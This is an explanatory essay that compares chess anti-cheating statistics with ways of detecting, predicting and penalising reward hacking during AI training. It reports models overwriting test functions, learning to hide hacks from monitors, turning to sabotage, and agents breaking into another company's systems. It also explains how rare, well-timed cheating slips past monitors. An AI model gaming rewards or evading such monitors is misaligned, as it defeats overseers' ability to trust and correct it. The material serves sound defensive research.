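max(0, S + k log(0.03/0.01) + (n − k) log(0.97/0.99))

A batch of 1,000 rollouts with 25 flags adds 27.5 − 19.9 = 7.6 to the total. A batch with 10 flags adds 11.0 − 20.2 = −9.2, which usually resets the total to zero. A batch needs at least 19 flags to raise the total.

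After 50 batches with 10 flags each, a plain running sum would be at about −461. Batches with 30 flags add about 13 each, so it would take about 35 of them to bring the sum back to zero. The CUSUM total would already be at zero, so a single batch with 30 flags would push it past a threshold of 7. The first batch after the CUSUM's last reset is also a natural estimate of when the change began.

A CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality does, because a CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, and the examiner can only control how often this happens. If the batches are independent and the 1% rate is right, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h batches, or about 1,100 batches for h = 7. The rule may also be slow to detect a change smaller than the one it is set up to find. If the flag rate rises only to 1.5%, for example, the average batch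 still lowers the total by 3.6.

### Dating the start of hacking in CHERRL

To test an onset detector, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment built for this purpose. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores written answers against a list of criteria. One of CHERRL's two judges gives an ordinary score, and the other adds 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. The model in training receives only the sum, but the researchers record both parts.

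They place the onset at the first step where the average bonus reaches a set level and at least a set share of the top-scoring answers show the feature. Both figures are averages over five neighbouring steps. Since no pair of levels is obviously right, the researchers combine three levels for the bonus (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The most common of the 12 resulting steps is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it.

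Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with four features for each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They gave the training logs to their language-model agent, RHDA, which could see the prompts, answers, criteria and total rewards but not the separate bonus. RHDA compares early and late answers, guesses which shortcut the model has learned, counts how often it appears, and searches for the steps where it becomes common. The table compares RHDA with a general coding agent, Claude Code, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. All three used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus.

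| Run | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |

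RHDA's errors total 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code. Of RHDA's total, 82 steps come from the format run, in which the habit spread so gradually that the reference interval is 142 steps wide. That error partly reflects a difference in what counts as "onset".

RHDA analyzed complete logs after training had finished, and each run contained a single planted feature. All six test runs contained hacking, so the errors don't show how often RHDA would raise an alarm on a clean run. Its main advantage over a CUSUM is that it doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what to count. A laboratory could use such an agent to identify the shortcut and then run a CUSUM on later batches.

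Training may reinforce a shortcut early if it happens to accompany good work, though these six runs are too few to establish this. In the first 60 steps of the two self-praise runs, the odds of self-praise were only a little over half as high for good answers as for poor ones, and the onset came after step 450. In the three runs where the shortcut was about equally common in good and poor answers, the onset came between steps 68 and 116.

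### Predicting the onset before the run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict before training starts when reward hacking will begin. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking once its hacks outnumber its correct answers. A model with 30% hacks, 20% correct answers and 50% other failures would meet the second definition but not the first.

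Their main experiment uses programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentions but does not show the function that will test the solution. If the model writes its own version of that function, the grader accepts any solution that passes the model's version.

SimHack leaves out the model's parameters and instead stores three probabilities for each problem: one for a correct answer, one for a hack and one for anything else. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards. A successful hack on one problem can also make hacks on other problems more likely. Deng and colleagues estimate the strength of these effects from real training runs.

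They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues ran each recipe ten times to check the predictions:

| Prediction from | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
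|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The second row shows how much the onset varies by chance. Even the median of five real runs of a recipe predicted the onset in the other five poorly. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has zero error for both methods. Probably none of its runs reached the 50% mark, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

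A laboratory that wants to stop training before hacking takes over cares more about the runs that start hacking early. SimHack's estimate of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset was only slightly better than an estimate from five real runs, with a loss of 0.079 against 0.083.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four orderings of the training problems with a late predicted onset of hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first or sampling more rollouts per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. A model's hacking rate before training did not reliably predict when the onset would come. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model.

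SimHack can predict only for problems from the pool it was fitted to. Both models come from the Qwen3 family. Deng and colleagues had to label the hacks in the reference runs, so the method cannot predict when a hack that nobody has noticed will begin.

### Moving baselines and shared checkpoints

Running tests depend on a fixed description of honest behaviour, but training changes that behaviour. A model may learn to write longer programs or more tests of its own, and a monitor may wrongly flag these more often. Suppose this raises the flag rate on honest rollouts from 1% to 2%. Each batch of 1,000 then adds about 2.0 to the CUSUM total on average, so the total reaches 7 after about four batches even if the model never hacks. An e-process has the same weakness, because its factors no longer average 1 once the honest p-values shift. Turk and Polson warn of the same problem with chess players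 who improve or change their openings.

Measuring each checkpoint again with the known loopholes closed, as described earlier, also works here. This gives a new honest flag rate for each checkpoint, and the examiner tests how far the flag rate with the loopholes open exceeds it.

The other difficulty is that rollouts in a batch are not independent. In Deng and colleagues' standard setup, each training step uses 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the 256 rollouts share one checkpoint and only 16 problems. Suppose the batch of 1,000 in the CUSUM example consists of 50 problems with 20 rollouts each. If the monitor wrongly flags the honest solution to one problem, it can produce 20 false flags. Five more flags on other problems bring the batch to 25, and the CUSUM total rises by 7.6.

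The examiner can count flagged problems instead of flagged rollouts, or compute one p-value per batch by comparing it with earlier batches known to be free of reward hacking. Either approach gives less evidence per step than treating every rollout as independent would. Comparing two training recipes is harder, because all the checkpoints in a run share one history. If the model happens to discover a hack at step 50, that affects every later batch, so each training run counts as a single observation of the onset of hacking, however many rollouts it contains.

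## Rare and concealed cheating

Almost any test will eventually catch a chess player who copies an engine all game. Getting help only once or twice a game leaves much less evidence and can still give the player a large advantage. An agent that cheats in one rollout out of a hundred also leaves much less evidence than one that cheats in every rollout.

### What one good move is worth

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, the computer scientist Daniel Keren measured the gain from occasional cheating. He had two copies of Stockfish play each other at an Elo rating of 1500 and gave White a few moves from a full-strength copy. He computed each average over a million games.

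Without help, White scored about 0.51 points per game, slightly more than half because White moves first. One strong move per game gave no gain when played at a random moment (0.512), but raised the score to 0.71 when played at a well-chosen one. Two well-timed moves raised it to 0.82, while five at random moments raised it only to 0.585. By the Elo formula, one well-timed move per game adds about 140 rating points and two add about 255.

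People would probably gain less than the engines, because they are worse at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engines with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines went on to score 0.81 and the people 0.64. Over all the positions he compared, people scored about 0.08 less. He subtracted this from 0.71 to estimate that people would score 0.63 with one well-timed move, and called the estimate conservative. But the gap was widest for large advantages, which a well-timed move creates, so the true figure could be lower.

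Cheating may also make people play worse on their own moves. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, ran an online tournament in which he told some players before each round that they would be cheats. According to von Hippel, in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, eight players rated about 1700 to 2300 played 56 games, and the organisers sent the cheats engine suggestions at moments they judged critical. The cheats could ignore a suggestion to avoid suspicion. PedroPinhata, in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, reports that the cheats played worse than usual on their own moves. Smerdon attributes this to distraction and some guilt, and adds that cheats may improve with practice. With eight players, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

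### How little it shows

Critics of Regan's method have long said that it cannot catch someone who cheats on a few critical moves per game. In *Littlewood's Law*, Regan (2013) accepts that if such a player's score is not statistically significant, the matter ends there.

A rough calculation supports the critics. Suppose each game has 30 usable moves and an honest player matches the engine on half of them. A cheat gets help in two hard positions per game, where he would otherwise have found the engine's move 30% of the time. Each assisted move then adds 0.7 matches on average. Over a nine-game tournament that makes 12.6 extra matches, against a standard deviation of 8.2, so his z-score rises by 1.5. About one honest player in 15 scores that high by luck. To reach FIDE's over-the-board threshold of 5, he would need help on six or seven moves per game.

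Analyzing more games makes rare cheating easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. At two assisted moves per game, the expected z-score reaches 5 after about 96 games. By then, an honest player whose rating is 200 points too low would have a z-score of about 3.

The cheat might be detected sooner from his results than from his moves. In Keren's engine games, White would score about 20.6 points in 40 games without help and 32.9 with two strong moves per game. The standard deviation is at most 3.2 points, so the z-score is about 3.9, or 2.4 with one strong move per game. But this evidence weakens as the cheat's rating rises to match his results, and an improving junior would produce the same pattern.

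Turk and Polson simulated a cheat who gets help only after the hardest positions in each 40-move game. They monitored him with their e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier, at a permitted false positive rate of 1%:

| Assisted moves per game | Cheats flagged within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Keren's two moves are well below the level at which this monitor starts to work, though the comparison is rough because Turk and Polson's simulated games contain no chess positions.

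### Moving the good moves to harder positions

Turk and Polson also prove that a cheat can improve the timing of his good moves without changing Regan's z-score. A player's moves affect z only through the number that match the engine's. If a player finds the engine's move in one more hard position and misses it in one more easy position, z stays the same. Average centipawn loss also stays the same if the player makes the same errors in a different order.

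In the earlier example of 100 positions, 50 are easy (r = 0.9) and 50 are hard (r = 0.3). A typical honest player matches on 45 of the easy positions and 15 of the hard ones. A cheat who matches on 30 of each also has 60 matches in total, so both players have a z-score of 0.

The proof covers only statistics that ignore which positions the good moves were played in. Regan's model gives every position its own probability, so an analyst could apply the same formula to the 50 hard positions alone. The honest player would still have a z-score of 0, and the cheat would have (30 − 15)/√10.5, or 4.6. The outfit statistic from exam marking would also differ, at 1.0 for the honest player and 2.6 for the cheat. The analyst would have to define "hard" before looking at the moves, to avoid choosing the positions that look worst for the player.

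Exact concealment would also weaken the cheat's play. The cheat in this example misses 20 of the 50 obvious moves, while the honest player misses 5. An obvious move is often a recapture, and a player who fails to recapture usually loses a piece. A more practical cheat would keep playing the obvious moves and let his total rise a little.

Turk and Polson's own remedy is a statistic that depends on the order of events. If q_t is the quality of move t and c_t is the difficulty of the position in which the player made it, they compute

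A = ½ Σ q_t (c_{t−1} − c_{t+1})

Suppose every position has difficulty 0 except the one at move 10, which has difficulty 1. A good move at move 11 then raises A, one at move 9 lowers it, and one at move 10 has no effect.

This is odd because a player who gets help in a hard position plays the good move there, not one move later. Turk and Polson's main simulation includes this delay. Their full detector combines six quantities of this kind, some of which use the running count of engine matches and might respond to help in the hard position itself. But in that simulation, A alone did almost as well as all six (ROC AUC of 0.619 compared with 0.624).

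One test of the detector simulated a cheat whose totals match those of honest play. Honest games were generated with an average centipawn loss of 4.27, typical of Magnus Carlsen, and the moves within each game were then rearranged. On these games, Regan's z-score had a ROC AUC of exactly 0.50, as the proof requires, and the order-sensitive detector had 0.75. The e-process flagged 61% of the cheats within 40 games and 0.3% of the honest players.

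They then compared the rearranged games with games by a cheat who gets a little help on every move. These are the ROC AUCs for a single game:

| Type of cheating | Totals only | Order only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Same totals, better timing | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Each detector misses the cheating that the other catches, so Turk and Polson recommend using both. The 0.95 is much higher than the 0.75 for what seems to be the same kind of rearrangement, so the numbers probably depend heavily on the details of the simulation. A convincing test would need real games with help added at known moves.

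### Honest games that look assisted

A more sensitive test for rare cheating must also avoid flagging honest people when they play very well. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, conclude from the pre-engine games mentioned earlier that there is a serious risk of many false positives and that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe evidence of cheating.

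The software, available from the University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*, computes the average centipawn loss and the share of moves after the opening that the engine rates as good as its best move. The blog article *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015) describes how the software's developers narrowed 120,000 games to the 250 most suspicious and analysed those more deeply. One was a New York game from 1889, in which Max Weiss played 26 perfect moves in a row.

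The article also describes a modern case in which Shakhriyar Mamedyarov accused his opponent, Igor Kurnosov, of cheating. Kurnosov had played only six perfect moves, too few for the method to flag even if he had cheated. An arbiter's investigation cleared him.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro found that the share of matching moves for the same game changes with the engine's search depth, and can even change between identical runs if the engine uses several processor threads. These differences may average out over hundreds of moves, but a case that rests on two or three moves could depend on them.

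Human judgment doesn't reliably catch the cheating that statistical tests miss. After Smerdon's tournament, players could accuse their opponents of cheating. They gained a point for a correct accusation and lost a point for a wrong one, while an accused cheat lost 1.5 points. PedroPinhata reports that 69% of the accusations were correct. Smerdon compares this with 50% for guessing, which is the right comparison if about half the possible accusations were true.

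Opponents were no more suspicious of cheats who had played more engine moves. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Smerdon suspects that players were partly blaming someone else for their own bad play. A website that relies on reports from opponents would therefore receive many about honest players whose opponents had played badly.

Smerdon and von Hippel then showed games from the tournament to thousands of chess players in an online survey. Each person judged seven games and saw the players' approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move. The more than 4,000 people who verified their ratings were right about 54% of the time on average. People with over ten years of experience were right 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven right.

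von Hippel lists 45 people who got all seven right. They need not have any special skill, because 4,000 people with a 54% chance on each game would produce about 54 perfect scores by luck.

### One altered test

The comparisons with agents below are inferences, except where a named work reports the finding. An agent can gain even more from a single act than a chess player can. In Keren's work, two strong moves raised White from 0.51 to 0.82, but altering one test can take an agent from failure to full marks. In the coding environment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. A model can get the 3 points by overwriting one function.

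A rollout may contain hundreds of ordinary steps and only one that carries out a hack. Averaging a monitor's scores over the whole rollout dilutes the evidence, much as two assisted moves barely change how often a chess player's moves match an engine's over a whole game. Suppose a monitor gives each token of a 2,000-token response a suspicion score. The 40 tokens that carry out a hack score 0.9, and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.067, barely above the 0.05 of an honest response. A rule that counts tokens with scores above 0.7 would find all 40.

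*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* uses a rule of this kind. Its monitor reads a model's activations and flags a response if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. In one example, the score stays low through most of the reasoning and rises when the model decides to submit an object that compares equal to anything. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one that the researchers' fixed rules had labelled a hack. It separated hacking tokens from others with a ROC AUC of 0.995, though the researchers left out ambiguous passages, such as those in which the model only considered a hack.

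If the logs do not show the hack, an examiner has to look for a pattern over many rollouts. Suppose 5% of honest repairs fail a held-out check and every hacked one does. If the agent hacks 10% of the time, about 50 rollouts are enough for an expected z-score of 3. If it hacks 1% of the time, the examiner needs about 4,700. A tenfold drop in the hacking rate requires roughly a hundred times as many rollouts. For the same reason, Regan's test needs many games to detect a player who rarely uses an engine.

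### Keeping some checks out of training

Chess websites keep their detection methods secret, partly so that cheats have to guess what the detectors measure. If a monitor's verdict affects the reward in training, the model gets feedback about the monitor on every rollout, which can teach it to hide reward hacking from that monitor.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reports that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The artificial monitors' mistakes followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to exploit them. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned 0.8 points on average, compared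 with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

Nobody can deploy such a monitor, because building it requires knowing which rollouts are hacks. But the result suggests that a laboratory should judge a monitor by the pattern of its mistakes as well as their number.

One defence is to keep some checks out of training. The researchers prepared the activation monitor described above before the model's reinforcement learning and did not change it afterwards. Hidden tests can also serve as such a check if they never affect the reward. If the training monitor's flags fall from 20% of rollouts to 1% while the failure rate on the hidden tests stays the same, the model has probably become better at avoiding flags without cheating any less.

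Such a check can lose its independence even if it is never part of the reward. Developers who repeatedly discard checkpoints that fail it, or adjust the training until the failures stop, are selecting for models that pass. Some of these models may pass because they hack in ways the check does not cover. A laboratory could keep another check, use it only occasionally, and avoid tuning anything to its results.

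Random audits can also find hacks that the monitor misses. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, an audit of 200 random rollouts has an 87% chance of including at least one. At a hacking rate of 0.1%, the chance drops to 18%, and the laboratory would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every hack. Because an audit covers few rollouts, the laboratory can use slower methods, such as having a person read the logs or running the task again with the loophole closed.

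Combining different kinds of signals makes cheating harder to conceal, as it did in Turk and Polson's simulation. A held-out check can expose an agent that deletes a failing test, and a network log can expose one that downloads a correct solution.

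## What happens after a flag

A chess player who scores above a threshold may still be innocent, and a public accusation can harm him even if an investigation later clears him. Chess organisations therefore take several steps before punishing a flagged player. Developers of AI agents have more options, because they can also change the task or the training. Some of these responses do much more damage than others when the flag is wrong.

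### Investigations and appeals in chess

FIDE's Fair Play Commission can reject a manifestly unfounded complaint at once. Under FIDE's rules, a complaint is unfounded if it is based only on the belief that someone plays too well for their rating. For other complaints, the commission can appoint a panel of up to three of its members. The panel considers physical evidence, eyewitness accounts and statistics, and it may ask a grandmaster for an opinion.

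If the panel unanimously finds the evidence too weak, it dismisses the case. Otherwise, it proposes a punishment, but only after it has told the player about the case in writing and let them submit statements and documents. The commission then votes on whether to send the case to FIDE's ethics commission for judgment. Cases that rest on a z-score above FIDE's threshold follow a separate fast-track procedure.

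All information about a complaint stays confidential until the investigation ends. The Fair Play Commission can refer anyone who reveals it earlier, including the person who complained, to the ethics commission.

The chess websites run their own appeals. According to Lichess' *Appeal*, a moderator who did not make the original decision reviews the evidence, and no step is automated. Lichess tries to answer within 72 hours and may decline to investigate after six months. Lichess does not say how many appeals succeed. Chess.com's low rate of successful appeals, mentioned earlier, could mean that its decisions are accurate, or that innocent players rarely have new evidence to offer.

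### The Kramnik case

FIDE also forbids people to allege cheating, publicly or privately, without acceptable grounds for a reasonable suspicion. A player may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a tournament. The commission can warn someone who makes an unfounded complaint, and it treats the offence as more serious if they spread the claim among players or on social media.

On 3 July 2026 FIDE's ethics chamber found that Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who had questioned Nakamura's winning streak, had broken this rule. The ruling, *Case no. 12/2025*, describes a campaign on the social network X that began in September 2023. Kramnik published statistics about named players and used phrases such as "draw your own conclusions". According to FIDE's management board, which brought one of the two complaints, he listed twelve top players in May 2024 under a heading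 that included "Cheating Tuesdays", his name for Chess.com's Titled Tuesday.

The chamber found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges. Its three members agreed that he had bullied other players online and failed to act as a role model. Two of the three also found that he had made reckless accusations. They held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation even if nobody writes "he cheated". They noted that nobody had scientifically validated his method and that FIDE had a confidential procedure he could have used. They wrote that even if his analysis justified a private inquiry, it did not justify going public.

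The chamber banned him from FIDE competitions and most official roles in chess for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

Kramnik argued that accurate statistics are not an accusation and that he was not responsible for how others read them. He described his posts as requests for investigations that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored. He said "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event and did not refer to particular players. He also said he had been defending himself against insults and that the Fair Play Commission had no authority over the matter.

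The chamber's chairman, Khaled Arfa, agreed about the bullying and the ban but dissented on the charge of reckless accusations. He wrote that publishing statistics cannot in itself be an accusation. He added that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, citing complaints by Fabiano Caruana and other leading players. But Caruana's complaint was about Titled Tuesday in general, which is little evidence against any particular player. The majority's reading also fits the May 2024 list better, because any ranking of unusual results will include some honest players, and the heading encouraged readers to suspect all twelve.

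The chamber argues that nobody responsible for other anti-cheating systems uses them to publish data about named individuals, but Chess.com did so in its 2022 report on Hans Niemann.

The harm to accused players can be severe. The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had caused panic attacks, serious problems with sleep and concentration, and suicidal thoughts in June 2024. He also lost 68 rapid rating points. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and said that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress. Kramnik has sued Navara for defamation.

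The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, whom Kramnik had repeatedly linked to cheating, died in October 2025 at 29. The Fair Play Commission's report mentions his death for context and does not suggest that the accusations caused it. It concludes that Kramnik's public allegations significantly affected several players, including Naroditsky. Regan analysed Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games for the commission and found no evidence of cheating.

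By 10 July, Kramnik had announced an appeal against his one-year FIDE ban, alleging repeated procedural violations, according to Aleshin's *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026) reported on 16 July that he had gone to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The court scheduled a hearing for 4 December, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). Kramnik also said in September that he was suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

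### What a missed hack costs

With AI agents, much of the concern is about the hacks that a monitor misses. A rewarded hack makes the model more likely to hack again, and it can also have effects beyond the original task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacks and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could exploit. The model learned to hack, and it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users.

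Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the hacks avoided the wider problem, and so did telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, even though the model still learned to hack.

This experiment shows that such a spread is possible but not how often it happens, because the researchers had primed the model to hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* uses tasks on which a model discovers the hack without priming. Its introduction mentions a more recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. One suggested explanation is unchecked reward hacking.

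### Repairing the environment

Closing the loophole is usually the best response when a developer can find it. One confirmed hack justifies the repair, because the loophole exists whether or not the agent meant to cheat. A mistaken repair mostly wastes some work, unless it makes the honest task harder, as hiding the tests did in ImpossibleBench.

A repair does not undo what the model has already learned. If a training run has rewarded the hack for hundreds of steps, the developer may have to return to a checkpoint from before the hacking began.

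Developers cannot repair loopholes they don't know about, and some graders have weaknesses nobody knows how to remove. In those cases, the developer can still drop a flagged rollout, so that the model learns nothing from it, or subtract a penalty from its reward.

### An experiment with penalties and dropped rollouts

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared these responses in the coding environment described earlier, where a model can overwrite the function that tests its program. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps, with ten runs of each setup. One monitor was a probe that read the model's activations, and the other was a language-model judge. In the basic setup, the model lost 3 points when flagged, the same number it earned for passing the tests, and the monitors' thresholds allowed about 5% false positives.

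| Setup | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No monitor | All runs hacked |
| No monitor, easier problems | 60% of runs hacked |
| Penalty from the probe or the judge | Most runs still hacked |
| Penalty half as large | No real reduction in hacking |
| Penalty twice as large and proportional to the monitor's score | 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers |
| Dropping rollouts that the probe flagged | The model did not change its activations to evade the probe, but still found hacks that the probe missed |

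Training with penalties from the judge Qwen3 235B also barely improved the model's ability to do the task. The model solved roughly 12% of the test problems before training and 12.7% after. With a more capable judge, GLM 5.1, it solved 19.4%, although the judges had performed similarly in tests before training.

The model had learned to hide hacks from the monitor, for example by adding reassuring explanations to its code. In three of the runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30–34% on the same answers.

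### When honest work pays better

The rewards in this experiment, 0.5 points for a program that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, help to explain the results. Let s be the share of problems that the model can solve honestly, r the share of hacks that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. If the penalty is w times the 3 points for passing, the average rewards are

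honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3wf

hack = 3.5 − 3wr

Honest work therefore pays better when

w(r − f) > 1 − s

Wong, Engels and Nanda give an example in which the model solves 35% of problems, so the right-hand side is 0.65. A monitor that is right 90% of the time has r = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With a penalty of w = 1, the left-hand side is 0.8, so honest work has the higher expected reward. Halving the penalty lowers the left-hand side to 0.4, so hacking has the higher expected reward. A monitor that is right 70% of the time also gives 0.4 at w = 1, but doubling the penalty raises that to 0.8.

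This inequality is an inference from their reward scheme, and it suggests why easier problems help. If the model can solve 49% of them, the left-hand side only has to exceed 0.51. But the calculation assumes r stays fixed. A model that learns to evade the monitor lowers r, and a larger penalty increases the incentive to evade.

Wong, Engels and Nanda then tried an improved setup in two other environments, with easier problems and a lower threshold for flags. They also used a stronger judge and, with the probe, dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. In the first environment, a medical chat, the model could earn a partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Compared with no monitor, the improved judge reduced this hacking by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe by 22.4, with little or no loss of performance.

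In the other environment, the model wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training. The researchers conclude that monitoring is not a substitute for careful environment design.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* reports better results with activation monitors. Lowering the reward of flagged answers kept hacking near zero in all three training runs. The difference may come from what the monitors were trained to detect, since Wong, Engels and Nanda's probe also suppressed hacking after they trained it on examples of the same hack.

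A more direct method in the same work trains the model's parameters to lower the monitor's score. This mostly failed in longer runs. By step 720, the monitors no longer flagged known hacks at their original thresholds, even in runs where hacking had stayed rare.

### Wrong flags in training

Dropping an honest rollout by mistake usually does little harm, because a training step contains many others. Penalizing honest work can do more harm, especially if the monitor keeps making the same mistake.

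Suppose a model has two honest ways of programming. It solves 50% of problems when it writes its own tests first and 35% when it doesn't. The tests often look like tampering, so the monitor flags 40% of the attempts that include them and 5% of the others. With the rewards above and a penalty of 3 points per flag, attempts with tests earn an average of 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 points and attempts without them earn 1.55 − 0.15 = 1.4, so training would teach the model to stop writing tests.

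If the developer drops the flagged attempts instead, the better method still earns 2.0 points on the attempts that remain, compared with 1.55 for the worse one. The model learns from fewer examples, but they still favour the better method. (This assumes that the monitor flags successful and failed attempts equally often. If it flags mainly the successes, dropping them also gives the wrong lesson.)

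The disadvantage of dropping rollouts is that every missed hack keeps its full reward, which matters most once hacking is common. Suppose 200 of the 256 attempts in a training step are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of them. Twenty hacks remain, along with at most 56 honest attempts. If the model solves 20% of problems honestly, only about 11 of the honest attempts are correct, so most of the successes it learns from are hacks. At that point it makes more sense to stop the run and repair the environment.

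### Voiding a benchmark score

A wrong flag in an evaluation can mislead the people who rely on the score, although it does not change the model. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks. It solves 300 without hacking, hacks 40 and fails 160, for an apparent score of 68%. If the evaluator counts the hacks as failures, the score is 60%. If the evaluator instead removes the 40 hacked tasks from the total, the score is 300 out of 460, or 65%, which is too high if the agent mainly hacked tasks it couldn't solve.

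Now suppose the monitor also flags 30 honest solutions. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 60% to 54%. Someone choosing a coding agent might pick a worse one as a result. If the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, the lower score would make the agent look safer than it is.

The evaluator can often avoid having to decide whether to void a flagged result by closing the loophole and running the flagged tasks again. If that isn't possible, a person should read the logs before the evaluator voids a result. Chess procedure also suggests letting the agent's developer reply before publication, because the developer may know of an innocent explanation, such as a tool the instructions allowed.

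### Choosing a threshold for each response

A single threshold cannot suit all these responses. Let F be the cost of responding to an honest rollout and M the cost of failing to respond to a hack. Responding is worthwhile if the probability of a hack is greater than

F / (F + M)

The table applies this rule with invented costs. The last two columns, calculated with Bayes' rule, show how strong the evidence must be, measured by how many times more likely a hack is to produce it than honest work is.

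| Response | F : M | Respond above | Evidence needed, base rate 1% | Evidence needed, base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a person | 1 : 19 | 5% | 5 times | none |
| Drop the rollout | 1 : 4 | 20% | 25 times | none |
| Penalise the rollout | 1 : 1 | 50% | 99 times | 2.3 times |
| Void one result | 4 : 1 | 80% | 396 times | 9.3 times |
| Void the whole score | 99 : 1 | 99% | 9,801 times | 231 times |

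The hypothetical monitor from earlier catches 80% of hacks and flags 1% of honest rollouts, so it is 80 times as likely to flag a hack as an honest rollout. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, a flag justifies dropping the rollout or sending it to a person, but not penalising it. If 30% are hacks, the same flag is enough to penalise the rollout or void one result. A flag is never enough by itself to void a whole score.

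Human review can begin at a low threshold because a person can still correct the monitor's mistakes, but reviewers' time limits how many flags they can check. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags about 108 of every 10,000 rollouts, and reading them at 15 minutes each takes about 27 hours.

Wong, Engels and Nanda recommend that monitors used in training catch as many hacks as possible, even if this means more false positives. That fits the lower thresholds for dropping and penalising rollouts, as long as the false positives are not concentrated on one honest method. A developer can check this by running the monitor on honest rollouts and comparing how often it flags each method before penalising any flagged rollouts.
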